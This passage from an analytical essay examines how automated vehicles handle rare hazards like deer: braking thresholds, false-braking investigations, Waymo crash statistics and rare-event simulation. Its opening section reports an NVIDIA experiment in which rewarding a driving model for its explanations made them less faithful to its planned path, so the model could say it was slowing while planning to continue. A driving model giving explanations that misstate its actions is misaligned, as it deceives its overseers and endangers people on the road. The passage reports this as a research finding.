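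A good explanation doesn't guarantee a good decision. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to improve a version of the model and tried several rewards, again on recorded clips.

| Training | Quality of explanation (0 to 5) | Match between explanation and path (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
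| With an added reward for matching the path | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With an added reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for its explanations, the explanations improved but matched the vehicle's planned path less often. Such a model could write that it is slowing for a deer while planning to continue at full speed. Rewarding safety directly reduced close encounters the most.

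Other comparisons also suggest that reasoning isn't enough by itself. Xu and colleagues describe three reasoning models in Waymo's competition. One of them, *Poutine*, scored 7.99, the highest of any method they discuss, but another, *AutoVLA*, scored 7.56, almost the same as a small model that didn't reason (7.54). The models also differed in their training data and rewards. But Xu and colleagues found that extra data from other sources helped *Poutine* and *AutoVLA* more than it helped models without language. They suggest that reasoning helps a model apply what it learned in one setting to another, a kind of transfer that the signal-to-noise argument leaves out.

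Small models without these components can also do well. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a controller with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. The controller trained in under a day on eight processors and scored higher than both in NVIDIA's own simulator. This shows that a good simulation score doesn't require a large reasoning model, but not which model would handle an unfamiliar hazard better on the road.

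Reasoning also takes time. *Alpamayo-R1* takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan with an explanation and 29 without one. At 25 m/s, the vehicle travels 1.75 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds. That distance matters little if the explanation leads the vehicle to slow down well before a deer reaches the lane. If the deer is already there, the vehicle would do better to brake before generating an explanation.

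Larger models are slower still. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in 2026, has 32 billion parameters and leads a benchmark of questions about driving videos, 15 points ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. NVIDIA intends developers to run it in data centres, where it can label recordings and train smaller models for use in cars. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) covers fitting such models into a vehicle. A smaller model trained to copy a larger one still depends on its training clips, so developers would have to include plenty of rare hazards in those clips too.

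## When does guarding against a deer make a rear-end collision more likely?

A controller that has learned to recognise deer must also choose how strongly to react to them. If the vehicle brakes hard, the driver behind may run into it, and if it swerves, it may hit an oncoming car or a tree. These dangers are the same whether the deer is real or the controller has misclassified a shadow as one.

### Braking or swerving

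At high speed, swerving around a deer takes less road than stopping. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) has to move two metres sideways to miss a deer, and its tyres can accelerate it sideways at 5 m/s². The move takes about 0.9 seconds and 22 metres of road, while stopping at 8 m/s² takes 39 metres. If the deer is between 22 and 39 metres ahead, a swerve could avoid it when braking alone would not.

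But the vehicle is then moving sideways at about 4.5 m/s and needs another two metres to straighten out. It ends up four metres to the side of where it started, which is more than the width of a typical American lane. On a two-lane country road, that puts it in front of oncoming traffic or among the trees. The deer may also run the same way.

Crash records support the Wisconsin transport department's advice to brake firmly and stay in lane. In NHTSA's 2023 figures, about 2.7% of crashes into trees and 2.4% of head-on crashes were fatal, compared with 0.06% of crashes with animals. A driver who swerves to avoid a deer therefore risks a crash that is about 40 times as likely to be fatal as hitting it. Even if swerving always missed the deer and braking always hit it, swerving would save lives only if it ended in a tree or an oncoming car less than about 2.5% of the time.

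The factor of 40 is probably too high, because many drivers who hit trees were drunk or speeding and weren't avoiding anything. Better evidence would compare drivers who swerved with drivers who braked for similar deer, but police crash counts don't allow that comparison. Even if the true factor were only four, a swerve with a one in three chance of hitting a tree would still be a mistake.

An automated vehicle has one advantage over a human driver here: its sensors cover all sides at once, so it may already have detected that the next lane is empty. Moving into an empty lane on a wide highway carries little of this risk. On a narrow road with trees on one side and traffic on the other, the vehicle has the same two options as a human driver.

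### Why most hard stops could be for nothing

Braking in the lane carries its own risk, which depends on how often the vehicle brakes hard when there is no hazard or the hazard does not require it. Engineers call this false braking. When the real hazard is rare, most hard braking can be false even with a very good detector.

As an illustration, suppose a vehicle meets a real deer emergency once every 100,000 miles, detects 99% of these emergencies, and has one false alarm every 10,000 miles. Over a million miles, it would brake hard for an average of 9.9 of the ten real emergencies and for 100 false alarms. Only about 9% of its hard stops (9.9 of 109.9) would be justified.

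The same detector looks much better when the hazard is common. The table holds the 99% detection rate and the false alarm rate fixed and changes only how often a real emergency occurs.

| Real emergencies | Justified stops per million miles | False stops per million miles | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 990 | 100 | 91% |
| One per 10,000 miles | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| One per 100,000 miles | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
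| One per million miles | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |

Cars that brake suddenly ahead might belong in the first row, deer in rural Michigan in the second and deer in a city centre in the third. Better detection hardly helps when the hazard is rare. In the third row, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% increases the justified share only from 9.0% to 9.1%, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would increase it to about 50%.

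### The braking threshold

Whether the controller brakes too readily depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on the share of its stops that are justified. Let *p* be the probability, given the sensor data, that the deer is real. Let *r* be the chance that a following vehicle hits the car if it brakes hard, and let *H_r* and *H_d* be the harms of the rear-end crash and the deer strike. Assume for now that the car always avoids a real deer if it brakes and always hits it if it doesn't.

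1. If the vehicle brakes, the expected harm is *r* × *H_r*, whether or not the deer is real.
2. If it doesn't brake, the expected harm is *p* × *H_d*.
3. Braking is better when *p* × *H_d* is larger than *r* × *H_r*, which means

*p* > *r* × *H_r* / *H_d*

With *r* at 1% and equal harms, the vehicle should brake whenever it estimates more than a 1% chance that the deer is real. When the chance is barely above 1%, braking is still the right choice, even though there will be no deer 99 times in 100.

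The vehicle in the illustration is well above this threshold, since 9% of its alarms are real. If it ignored every alarm, it would hit ten deer per million miles. If it brakes for every alarm, it hits only the 0.1 deer it fails to detect and has about 1.1 rear-end crashes, for a total of about 1.2 crashes. Most of these crashes come from false alarms, so reducing false alarms is still worthwhile.

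The harms are rarely equal. In NHTSA's 2023 data, a rear-end crash was about 2.4 times as likely as an animal crash to be fatal and 2.2 times as likely to cause an injury, which raises the threshold for a deer to a little over 2%. A pedestrian crash was about 64 times as likely to be fatal as a rear-end crash, so by that measure the vehicle should brake if there is even a 1 in 6,400 chance that the shape ahead is a person. For an empty plastic bag, *H_d* is close to zero, so a hard stop isn't justified even if the bag is certainly there.

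Braking doesn't always prevent the crash, either. If it removes only a fraction *e* of the harm, the threshold becomes *r* × *H_r* / (*e* × *H_d*). When the deer steps out 20 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s, braking cuts the impact speed only to 22.5 m/s. That removes about 19% of the kinetic energy, and if harm is proportional to energy, a threshold of 1% rises to about 5%.

### The vehicle behind

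The chance of a crash from behind, *r*, changes from one moment to the next. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a crash only if its driver's reaction time is shorter than the time gap between them.

For illustration, suppose drivers' response times follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve with a long tail of slow responses) with a median of 1.1 seconds and a logarithmic spread of 0.4. The chance that the driver behind responds too late is then as follows.

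| Gap to the vehicle behind | Distance at 25 m/s | Chance of a crash, *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 12.5 m | 98% |
| 1 second | 25 m | 59% |
| 1.5 seconds | 37.5 m | 22% |
| 2 seconds | 50 m | 7% |
| 3 seconds | 75 m | 0.6% |
| Nobody behind | – | 0 |

If hitting a deer and being rear-ended are equally harmful, the right-hand column also gives the threshold for braking, which is how likely a deer must be before the vehicle brakes hard. With nobody behind, the vehicle can brake hard at the slightest sign of a deer, but with a tailgater half a second behind, it should do so only if a deer is almost certain. The case for braking readily is strongest on country roads before dawn, when deer are most common and there is often nobody behind.

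Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, describes the opposite case in Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*. A foam cooler falls off a truck on a busy highway, in front of an automated vehicle that is being tailgated. If the vehicle brakes hard, it may start a pile-up. In the formula, if *r* is 50% and the rear-end crash is ten times as harmful as hitting the cooler, the threshold is 500%, so the vehicle shouldn't brake hard even if the cooler is certain to be there.

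Braking moderately when confidence is low, then hard if confidence rises, reduces the risk of both hitting a deer and being hit from behind. If the follower copies the slowdown after a delay, the gap shrinks by the change in speed multiplied by the delay. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a full stop from 25 m/s shortens the gap by 37.5 metres, but slowing to 15 m/s shortens it by only 15. The brake lights also alert the driver behind. Slowing to 15 m/s cuts the vehicle's own braking distance from 39 to 14 metres and gives it more time to detect whether an object is a deer.

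### False braking on real roads

One large US investigation of false braking involved moderate slowdowns like these. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 after 354 complaints about Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). Drivers reported that their cars slowed suddenly on clear highways while a driver-assistance feature was controlling the speed, a fault commonly called phantom braking. Many said it was sunny, with shadows on the road.

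NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, without a recall. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars, roughly one for every 27, and no crashes. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, until the driver pressed the accelerator. By the arithmetic above, a following car that slowed the same way 1.5 seconds later would end up about 7 to 13 metres closer, and most highway gaps are longer than that. NHTSA likewise concluded that the cars behind didn't lose enough distance to cause a collision.

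Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem, but the number of reports is an imperfect measure of how often it happened because, as NHTSA notes, complaints rose around recalls and news stories. The agency also states that closing the case isn't a finding that no defect exists.

Harder braking has led to crashes. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after three reports of rear-end collisions in which a Cruise vehicle braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind. According to Associated Press (2024), the agency later reviewed 7,632 hard-braking events and found ten crashes with four injuries. Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis in August 2024 to update their software, and NHTSA then closed the case, according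 to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*.

Vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar fault. When a motorcyclist weaved through traffic and came up fast behind a Zoox vehicle, the software wrongly predicted a collision and "braked unnecessarily hard", according to recall documents NHTSA published. Two such crashes injured motorcyclists (Varghese, 2025, *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles*). The vehicles could also brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk (NHTSA, 2025). Zoox recalled all 258 vehicles, and NHTSA closed the investigation in March 2025.

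In both fleets, the controller treated a vehicle behind it as a reason to brake, although in the threshold formula a fast-approaching follower is a reason not to brake. Braking could only shorten the time the motorcyclist had to react. The harm *H_r* was also unusually high because a motorcyclist has no protective bodywork.

Cars with human drivers have the same problem with automatic emergency braking, which brakes much harder than Tesla's cruise control did. When NHTSA moved its investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord to a more detailed stage in April 2024, it had 1,294 complaints of emergency braking for no reason, 31 of which alleged a crash. NHTSA's and Honda's records together included 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might relate to the fault. A second investigation covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*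 (2025) lists 475 reports for them, three of which allege a crash. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) showed the case as still pending in December 2025, with no recall.

These cases give a rough idea of *r*.

| Vehicles | What was counted | Crashes | Crashes per event or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | About 25,900 reports of slowing | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise robotaxis | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | 0.13% |
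| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 reports of emergency braking | 3 | 0.6% |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 complaints of emergency braking | 31 | 2.4% |

Cruise's figure is the most useful, because it divides crashes by braking events and doesn't depend on who chose to complain. It is still rough, since some of the ten crashes may not have been rear-end collisions, and it comes from robotaxis on city streets, so it may not hold on a highway. The Honda percentages are probably too high, because drivers are more likely to complain about false braking that caused a crash. The 1% in the worked example lies between these estimates. If Cruise's 0.13% applied to braking for deer, a vehicle should brake when its confidence that a deer is there reaches about one in 760, assuming the two kinds of crash are equally harmful.

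Several Honda owners complained that dealers had called the unwanted braking normal. Honda told NHTSA that some customers had "an inadequate understanding" of the system. The threshold calculation partly supports Honda's explanation. Even a well-set system will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, so a single false stop can't prove a defect. Regulators need to know how often the system brakes falsely, how hard it brakes and how many of those stops end in a crash.

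### Who hits whom

In early crash data, other drivers ran into automated vehicles far more often than the reverse. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact in 6.1 million miles of Waymo's driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator on board. There were 18 contacts, including some as minor as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Fourteen were rear-end collisions, and in all of them the other vehicle hit the Waymo.

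False braking can't explain most of these rear-end collisions. The Waymo vehicle was standing still in eight, moving more slowly than the vehicle behind in four and slowing down in only two. Schwall and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if operators hadn't taken over, and this added 29 simulated contacts. In one of them, the Waymo vehicle ran into a vehicle that was slowing down ahead.

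Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, tested Waymo's software in simulations of 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. When the software replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, about three of 39 simulations, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind just as it had hit the original car, a kind of crash that careful driving by the vehicle in front does little to prevent.

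Both studies come from Waymo and describe software from several years ago. A 2023 essay from the same period, IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, is harsher. Written by a former NHTSA safety adviser, it puts the rate of rear-end collisions for self-driving cars at roughly twice that of cars driven by people. It gives no source or method for the figure, so readers can't check which vehicles it covers or how it counts their miles.

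A fleet can also have a high share of rear-end crashes without having a high rate of them. Rear-end collisions made up 78% of Waymo's actual contacts in 2019 and 2020, compared with 34% of crashes nationally, but Waymo's list included contacts too slight for most drivers to report. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 34 of them rear-end. An automated fleet that had only the 34 rear-end crashes over the same distance would have a rear-end share of 100% and the same rear-end rate as the human drivers.

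Companies now have to report serious crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but more recent reports show that a simple count of rear-end crashes is a poor measure of the effect of braking. In May 2024, a car hit a Waymo from behind on a Los Angeles freeway, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. By Waymo's account, the car was travelling at about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone. In June 2026, a speeding SUV in Scottsdale hit a Waymo that had stopped for a red light, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Neither account mentions sudden braking by the Waymo, yet a simple count would include both crashes along with the Zoox collisions. To find out whether false braking raises the rate of rear-end crashes, analysts have to separate crashes by what the automated vehicle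 was doing and why.

### Is the driver behind to blame?

Traffic law generally expects drivers to leave enough room to stop, and the first rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety forbids hitting anyone from behind. On this view, a vehicle that brakes for a shadow has done nothing wrong, and the driver who hits it was following too closely. One could therefore argue that the controller should not count these crashes when deciding whether to brake.

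But a controller that counted only the crashes it was at fault for would in effect set *H_r* to zero. The threshold would then also be zero, and the vehicle would brake hard for any shape that might be a deer, however unlikely. The passengers and the motorcyclist behind would suffer the same injuries regardless of who was at fault.

Safe following also depends on what the driver behind can expect. The following-distance formula lets a follower assume that the car ahead won't brake harder than a set limit, and people also assume that a car on an empty road won't stop without a reason. Scanlon and colleagues describe defensive driving as including both keeping a safe gap and "not surprising other road users". US regulators have taken a similar view, since Cruise and Zoox both recalled their software over crashes in which another road user hit their vehicles.

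Predictability can't override everything, since a vehicle should still brake for a real child even though the driver behind may be just as surprised. The argument for predictability does justify giving full weight to the following driver's safety and slowing early enough that a hard stop is seldom necessary.

### Animals that automated vehicles have hit

A low braking threshold doesn't help if the system doesn't detect even a possible animal. Popular Science describes dashcam footage in which a Tesla Model 3 hits a deer standing in the middle of the road without braking or steering away. The owner said that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. There are two informed guesses from outside Tesla about why the car didn't react. Mitra suggests that the deer was hard for the cameras to pick out because it was small and grey, stood against grey pavement and lined up with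 the road markings. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, adds that the network may have had too few training images of deer from that angle.

Full Self-Driving was also among the systems in the phantom braking investigation, so the same product has slowed for empty road and failed to slow for a deer. Changing the braking threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A lower threshold might have made the car brake for the deer, but it would also have caused more braking for shadows. Reducing both errors requires better evidence.

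A second kind of sensor can help distinguish real deer from false alarms. In the earlier illustration, suppose a lidar confirms 99% of the real deer that the cameras report but only 1% of their false alarms, and the two sensors' errors are independent. If the vehicle brakes only when both detect a deer, false stops fall from 100 to one per million miles, and the share of stops that are justified rises from 9% to 91%. The vehicle misses about 0.2 deer instead of 0.1, but with *r* at 1% its total crashes fall from 1.2 to 0.3. Real sensors are less independent than this, since heavy rain can affect both. Still, NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's phantom braking data coincided with the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

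More sensors can't help when an animal appears too late. Popular Science reports that a Waymo vehicle killed a pet dog in a collision the company called unavoidable. Whether the collision was avoidable depends on how far away the dog was when it came into view. At 25 mph, a vehicle that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 13 metres to stop, so it would hit a dog that ran out closer than that and stayed in its path.

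Small animals can also get into places that a vehicle's sensors don't cover. In 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, and the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet. Riggs told Popular Science that the robotaxi had no camera underneath because nobody had thought of that situation. A dog or cat can crawl under a parked vehicle, which could then start moving because its controller can't detect the animal.

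## How much testing does it take to measure safety against each hazard?

Driving a million miles without hitting a deer puts an upper limit on an automated vehicle's rate of deer crashes, though it can't prove that the rate is zero. The limit falls as the vehicle drives more miles without hitting one.

If a vehicle has *r* crashes per mile on average, and crashes are independent, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For small *r*, this is almost exactly e to the power −*rn*, which equals 5% when *rn* is 3.0. Any rate above 3/*n* would therefore produce a clean record less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

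95% upper limit on *r* ≈ 3 / *n*

After a million miles without a deer strike, the upper confidence limit on the strike rate is three per million miles, nearly 30 times the rate at which American drivers have police-reported animal crashes.

### Miles needed for each type of crash

To show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a vehicle must go without a crash for three times the average distance they drive between crashes. The table applies this to NHTSA's 2023 figures. The last column is for the fleet described earlier, whose 1,000 vehicles drive a total of 50 million miles a year.

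| Type of crash | Miles per crash, human drivers | Clean miles needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1.9 million | 5.6 million | 6 weeks |
| Live animal | 9.6 million | 29 million | 7 months |
| Pedestrian | 47 million | 141 million | 3 years |
| Fatal pedestrian | 480 million | 1.4 billion | 29 years |
| Fatal rear-end | 1.2 billion | 3.6 billion | 72 years |
| Train | 3.0 billion | 9.0 billion | 180 years |
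| Fatal animal | 15 billion | 45 billion | 890 years |

A vehicle that crashes half as often as human drivers has only a 22% chance of completing the required distance without a crash, and one that crashes a tenth as often has a 74% chance. The test can continue after a crash, but the required distance increases. The factor of 3 becomes 4.7 after one crash and 10.5 after five, so a vehicle that ran into the car ahead five times would need about 20 million miles instead of 5.6 million.

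Small improvements take much longer to demonstrate. Suppose a vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers. It would average 43 crashes over a distance in which they would have 54, but chance could easily move its count by ten in either direction. A test at 95% confidence would therefore detect the improvement only about half the time. Human drivers would have 54 fatal rear-end crashes in 65 billion miles, and 54 fatal animal crashes in about 800 billion.

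Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to automated vehicles in *Driving to safety* (2016). They concluded that clearly demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some cases hundreds of billions. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues quote this conclusion in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) as a reason to test in simulation.

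The rear-end row is the easiest to misuse, because a rear-end crash usually involves two vehicles. A human driver runs into the car ahead about once per 1.9 million miles and is hit from behind about as often, so the average driver is in a rear-end crash every 0.9 million miles. A company that compared all its rear-end crashes with the 1.9 million figure would make its vehicles look twice as bad as they are. This problem rarely arises with animal crashes, because most involve only one vehicle.

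Under-reporting matters more for animal collisions. Drivers file about one insurance claim for a deer strike per 2.5 million miles. If a fleet's sensors record every strike, claims are a fairer comparison than police reports, and the distance the fleet must drive without a strike falls from 29 million miles to 7.5 million.

The rule also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. A fleet could cover 29 million miles in city centres and encounter few deer. Companies update their software often, so a 29-year test of fatal pedestrian crashes would mostly measure versions that are no longer in use. Waymo pools the miles from all its driverless software versions, partly because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare.

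### Waymo's crashes by type

Comparing crash rates requires mileage as well as crash reports. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that only Waymo's mileage was available for its study. By June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways.

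On this measure, Waymo's vehicles had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone (about three crashes instead of the expected 58). The next table breaks down the injury crashes. Its confidence intervals assume that each Waymo count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, and that the expected number is exact.

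| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90 to over 99% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69 to 91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
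| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37 to 73% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement, even though controllers get more practice with braking cars than with any other hazard. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. The count includes crashes in which another vehicle ran into the Waymo, which its controller can do little to prevent.

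*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 driverless Waymo crashes that met this standard, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

Waymo vehicles ran into another vehicle in two of the two-vehicle crashes, 91% less often per mile than human drivers did (95% confidence interval: 63% to 98% less often). Other vehicles ran into Waymos 13 times, 40% less often than they run into human-driven cars (interval: 65% less often to 3% more often). If false braking were causing many extra rear-end crashes, other vehicles should hit Waymos more often than they hit human-driven cars, and these data don't suggest that. Good driving in other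 respects could still hide a smaller effect.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reached a similar result without using mileage, so it could include Cruise and other companies. Every rear-end crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so for human drivers the two roles are equally common. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024, the automated vehicle was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle. This ratio could also arise if other drivers hit automated vehicles unusually often, but the lower rate of such crashes that Teoh and colleagues found makes that explanation less likely, at least for Waymo.

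Both studies depend on reports that the companies write themselves. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts. It identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle had struck the other, according to the recorded point of contact. Jang therefore used the point of contact for the main result. Teoh and colleagues classified crashes from the written accounts, so their count of two may be too low.

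Some types of crash are still too rare to judge. Waymo vehicles had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, and the confidence interval runs from 68% fewer to 31% more. They had 19 secondary crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 30 expected, and that difference also isn't statistically significant on Waymo's own test. More data on human drivers wouldn't help much, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's small counts.

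Extra driving makes it easier to measure safety against a hazard. Teoh and colleagues had only one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, so their interval ran from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes to 69% more. Waymo's own figures, based on over five times the mileage, show a clear reduction in pedestrian injury crashes.

A count of zero crashes is strong evidence of safety only if the vehicles have driven enough miles. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths for Atlanta, where its vehicles had no such crashes in 8.6 million miles. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, zero crashes in 67 million miles give an upper limit of about 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

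Deaths are even harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have been in only about one over that distance. Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

### Which human drivers?

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or speeding. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline about the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a vehicle isn't necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than humans do, and they distinguish between how people drive on average and how well a person could drive.

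Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing today's drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In simulations, it does compare its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent-model human-driven vehicles.

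The choice of human benchmark matters more for some hazards than for others. Suppose, for illustration, that careful drivers have half as many injury crashes of every type as average drivers. Waymo would still have 93% fewer intersection crashes than careful drivers, but slightly more front-to-rear crashes. This assumption may set too harsh a standard for front-to-rear crashes, because careful drivers can't do much to avoid being hit from behind either.

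*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with professional drivers, using data on Uber and other ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's early driverless service had fewer crashes per mile than those drivers, and Cruise's had considerably more. The comparison covered only about a million miles for Waymo and about three quarters of a million for Cruise, so it mainly shows that one company's safety record is a poor guide to another's. Waymo says that public data on ride-hailing drivers don't cover enough types of outcome for a full comparison.

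The results depend heavily on where the human drivers used for comparison drove. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure upward for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its vehicles drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. This difference probably explains much of the rest. Using Teoh and colleagues' rate with the same correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%.

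Waymo's weighting is reasonable, since its taxis drive mostly in dense areas where people crash more often. But the weighting can't correct for the time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

The correction for unreported crashes matters most for front-to-rear crashes. Without it, the expected number falls from 169 to about 115, and Waymo's reduction falls from 48% to 23%, with an interval from 6 to 39%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with an airbag deployment, so they provide a check. There were 34 front-to-rear crashes of this kind, compared with 57 expected, a reduction of 41% with an interval from 17 to 59%. The improvement therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain.

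Driverless taxis also have fewer people on board to injure. The Waymo vehicle was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, and Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human crashes. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments are down by 82%, the same reduction as for injury crashes. The airbag data is a good answer for the overall rate of serious crashes, but it doesn't show how many passengers would have been hurt if every vehicle had been occupied.

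### What the record shows about animals

Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for crashes with animals, and even a figure of zero would be weak evidence of safety. At the national rate, human drivers would have 28 police-reported animal crashes in 271 million miles, but that rate includes rural roads. If animal crashes are as small a share of all crashes in Waymo's cities as in urban Texas (about one in 400), human drivers there would have only one or two in that distance. Waymo would then have to drive roughly half a billion miles without an animal crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

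The 97% reduction in single-vehicle injury crashes doesn't measure safety around deer either, because most crashes in that category involve vehicles leaving the road or hitting fixed objects. A vehicle could be excellent at staying in its lane and still fail to detect a deer.

An operator could measure the risk of deer strikes in far fewer miles by testing where deer are common. If deer strikes are 50 times as frequent on a test route as in the city, the test needs a fiftieth of the miles. The result applies only to that route, so the operator has to convert it to the mix of roads where the vehicle will actually drive. Engineers do the same in simulation, where they can choose how often a deer appears.

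### Making rare events common

Plain simulation, like road testing, needs many drives to measure rare crashes. To estimate a crash probability *p* with a typical error of 10%, a simulator has to produce about 100 crashes, which takes about 100/*p* drives. Rare-event simulation, usually done by importance sampling, makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the result to reflect their real frequency.

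Suppose a deer steps out close to the vehicle in one drive in 100,000, and the vehicle hits it in a tenth of those drives. The crash probability is one in a million, so plain simulation would need about 100 million drives.

1. The engineers make the deer appear 1,000 times too often, in one drive in 100.
2. They simulate 100,000 drives. The deer appears in about 1,000 of them, and the vehicle hits it about 100 times.
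3. They count each hit as 1/1,000 of a crash, because it came from an event that they had made 1,000 times too frequent.
4. The total is 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 crashes in 100,000 drives, or one in a million.

The answer is the same, but it takes a thousandth of the work. In general, each simulated crash gets the weight

weight = real probability of the drive / probability of the drive in the simulator

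The method can go wrong if the engineers make the wrong events more frequent. Suppose they simulate many more deer that walk across the road but, by mistake, make deer that bolt ten times rarer than in reality. A crash with a bolting deer then gets a weight of 10, as much as 10,000 crashes with walking deer. The estimate is still right on average, but most sets of simulations will contain no crash with a bolting deer, so it will usually be too low. When such a crash does appear, the estimate will be far too high.

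O'Kelly and colleagues showed in 2018 that a program could find which events were useful to make more frequent. They simulated about two kilometres of a California highway with the vehicle under test and five others, which followed driver models trained on recordings of real traffic. The program varied the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and angles, along with the drivers' habits, about 500 numbers in all.

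The method searched for dangerous combinations by running a batch of simulations and picking out the most dangerous, such as the worst 1%. It then made settings like theirs more likely in the next batch and repeated the process. The settings it arrived at boxed the test vehicle in and made the vehicles behind it about 20% faster. The resulting simulations had 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, and running them on many processors saved more time.

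These speed-ups leave out the simulations needed for the search. For a simple controller that used lidar, O'Kelly and colleagues ran 500,000 simulations for the search and another 100,000 for the estimate. For the rarest event they tested, 600,000 plain simulations would have given a smaller error. For a controller that used camera images, the search took only 20,000 simulations, and importance sampling was clearly better even with those counted.

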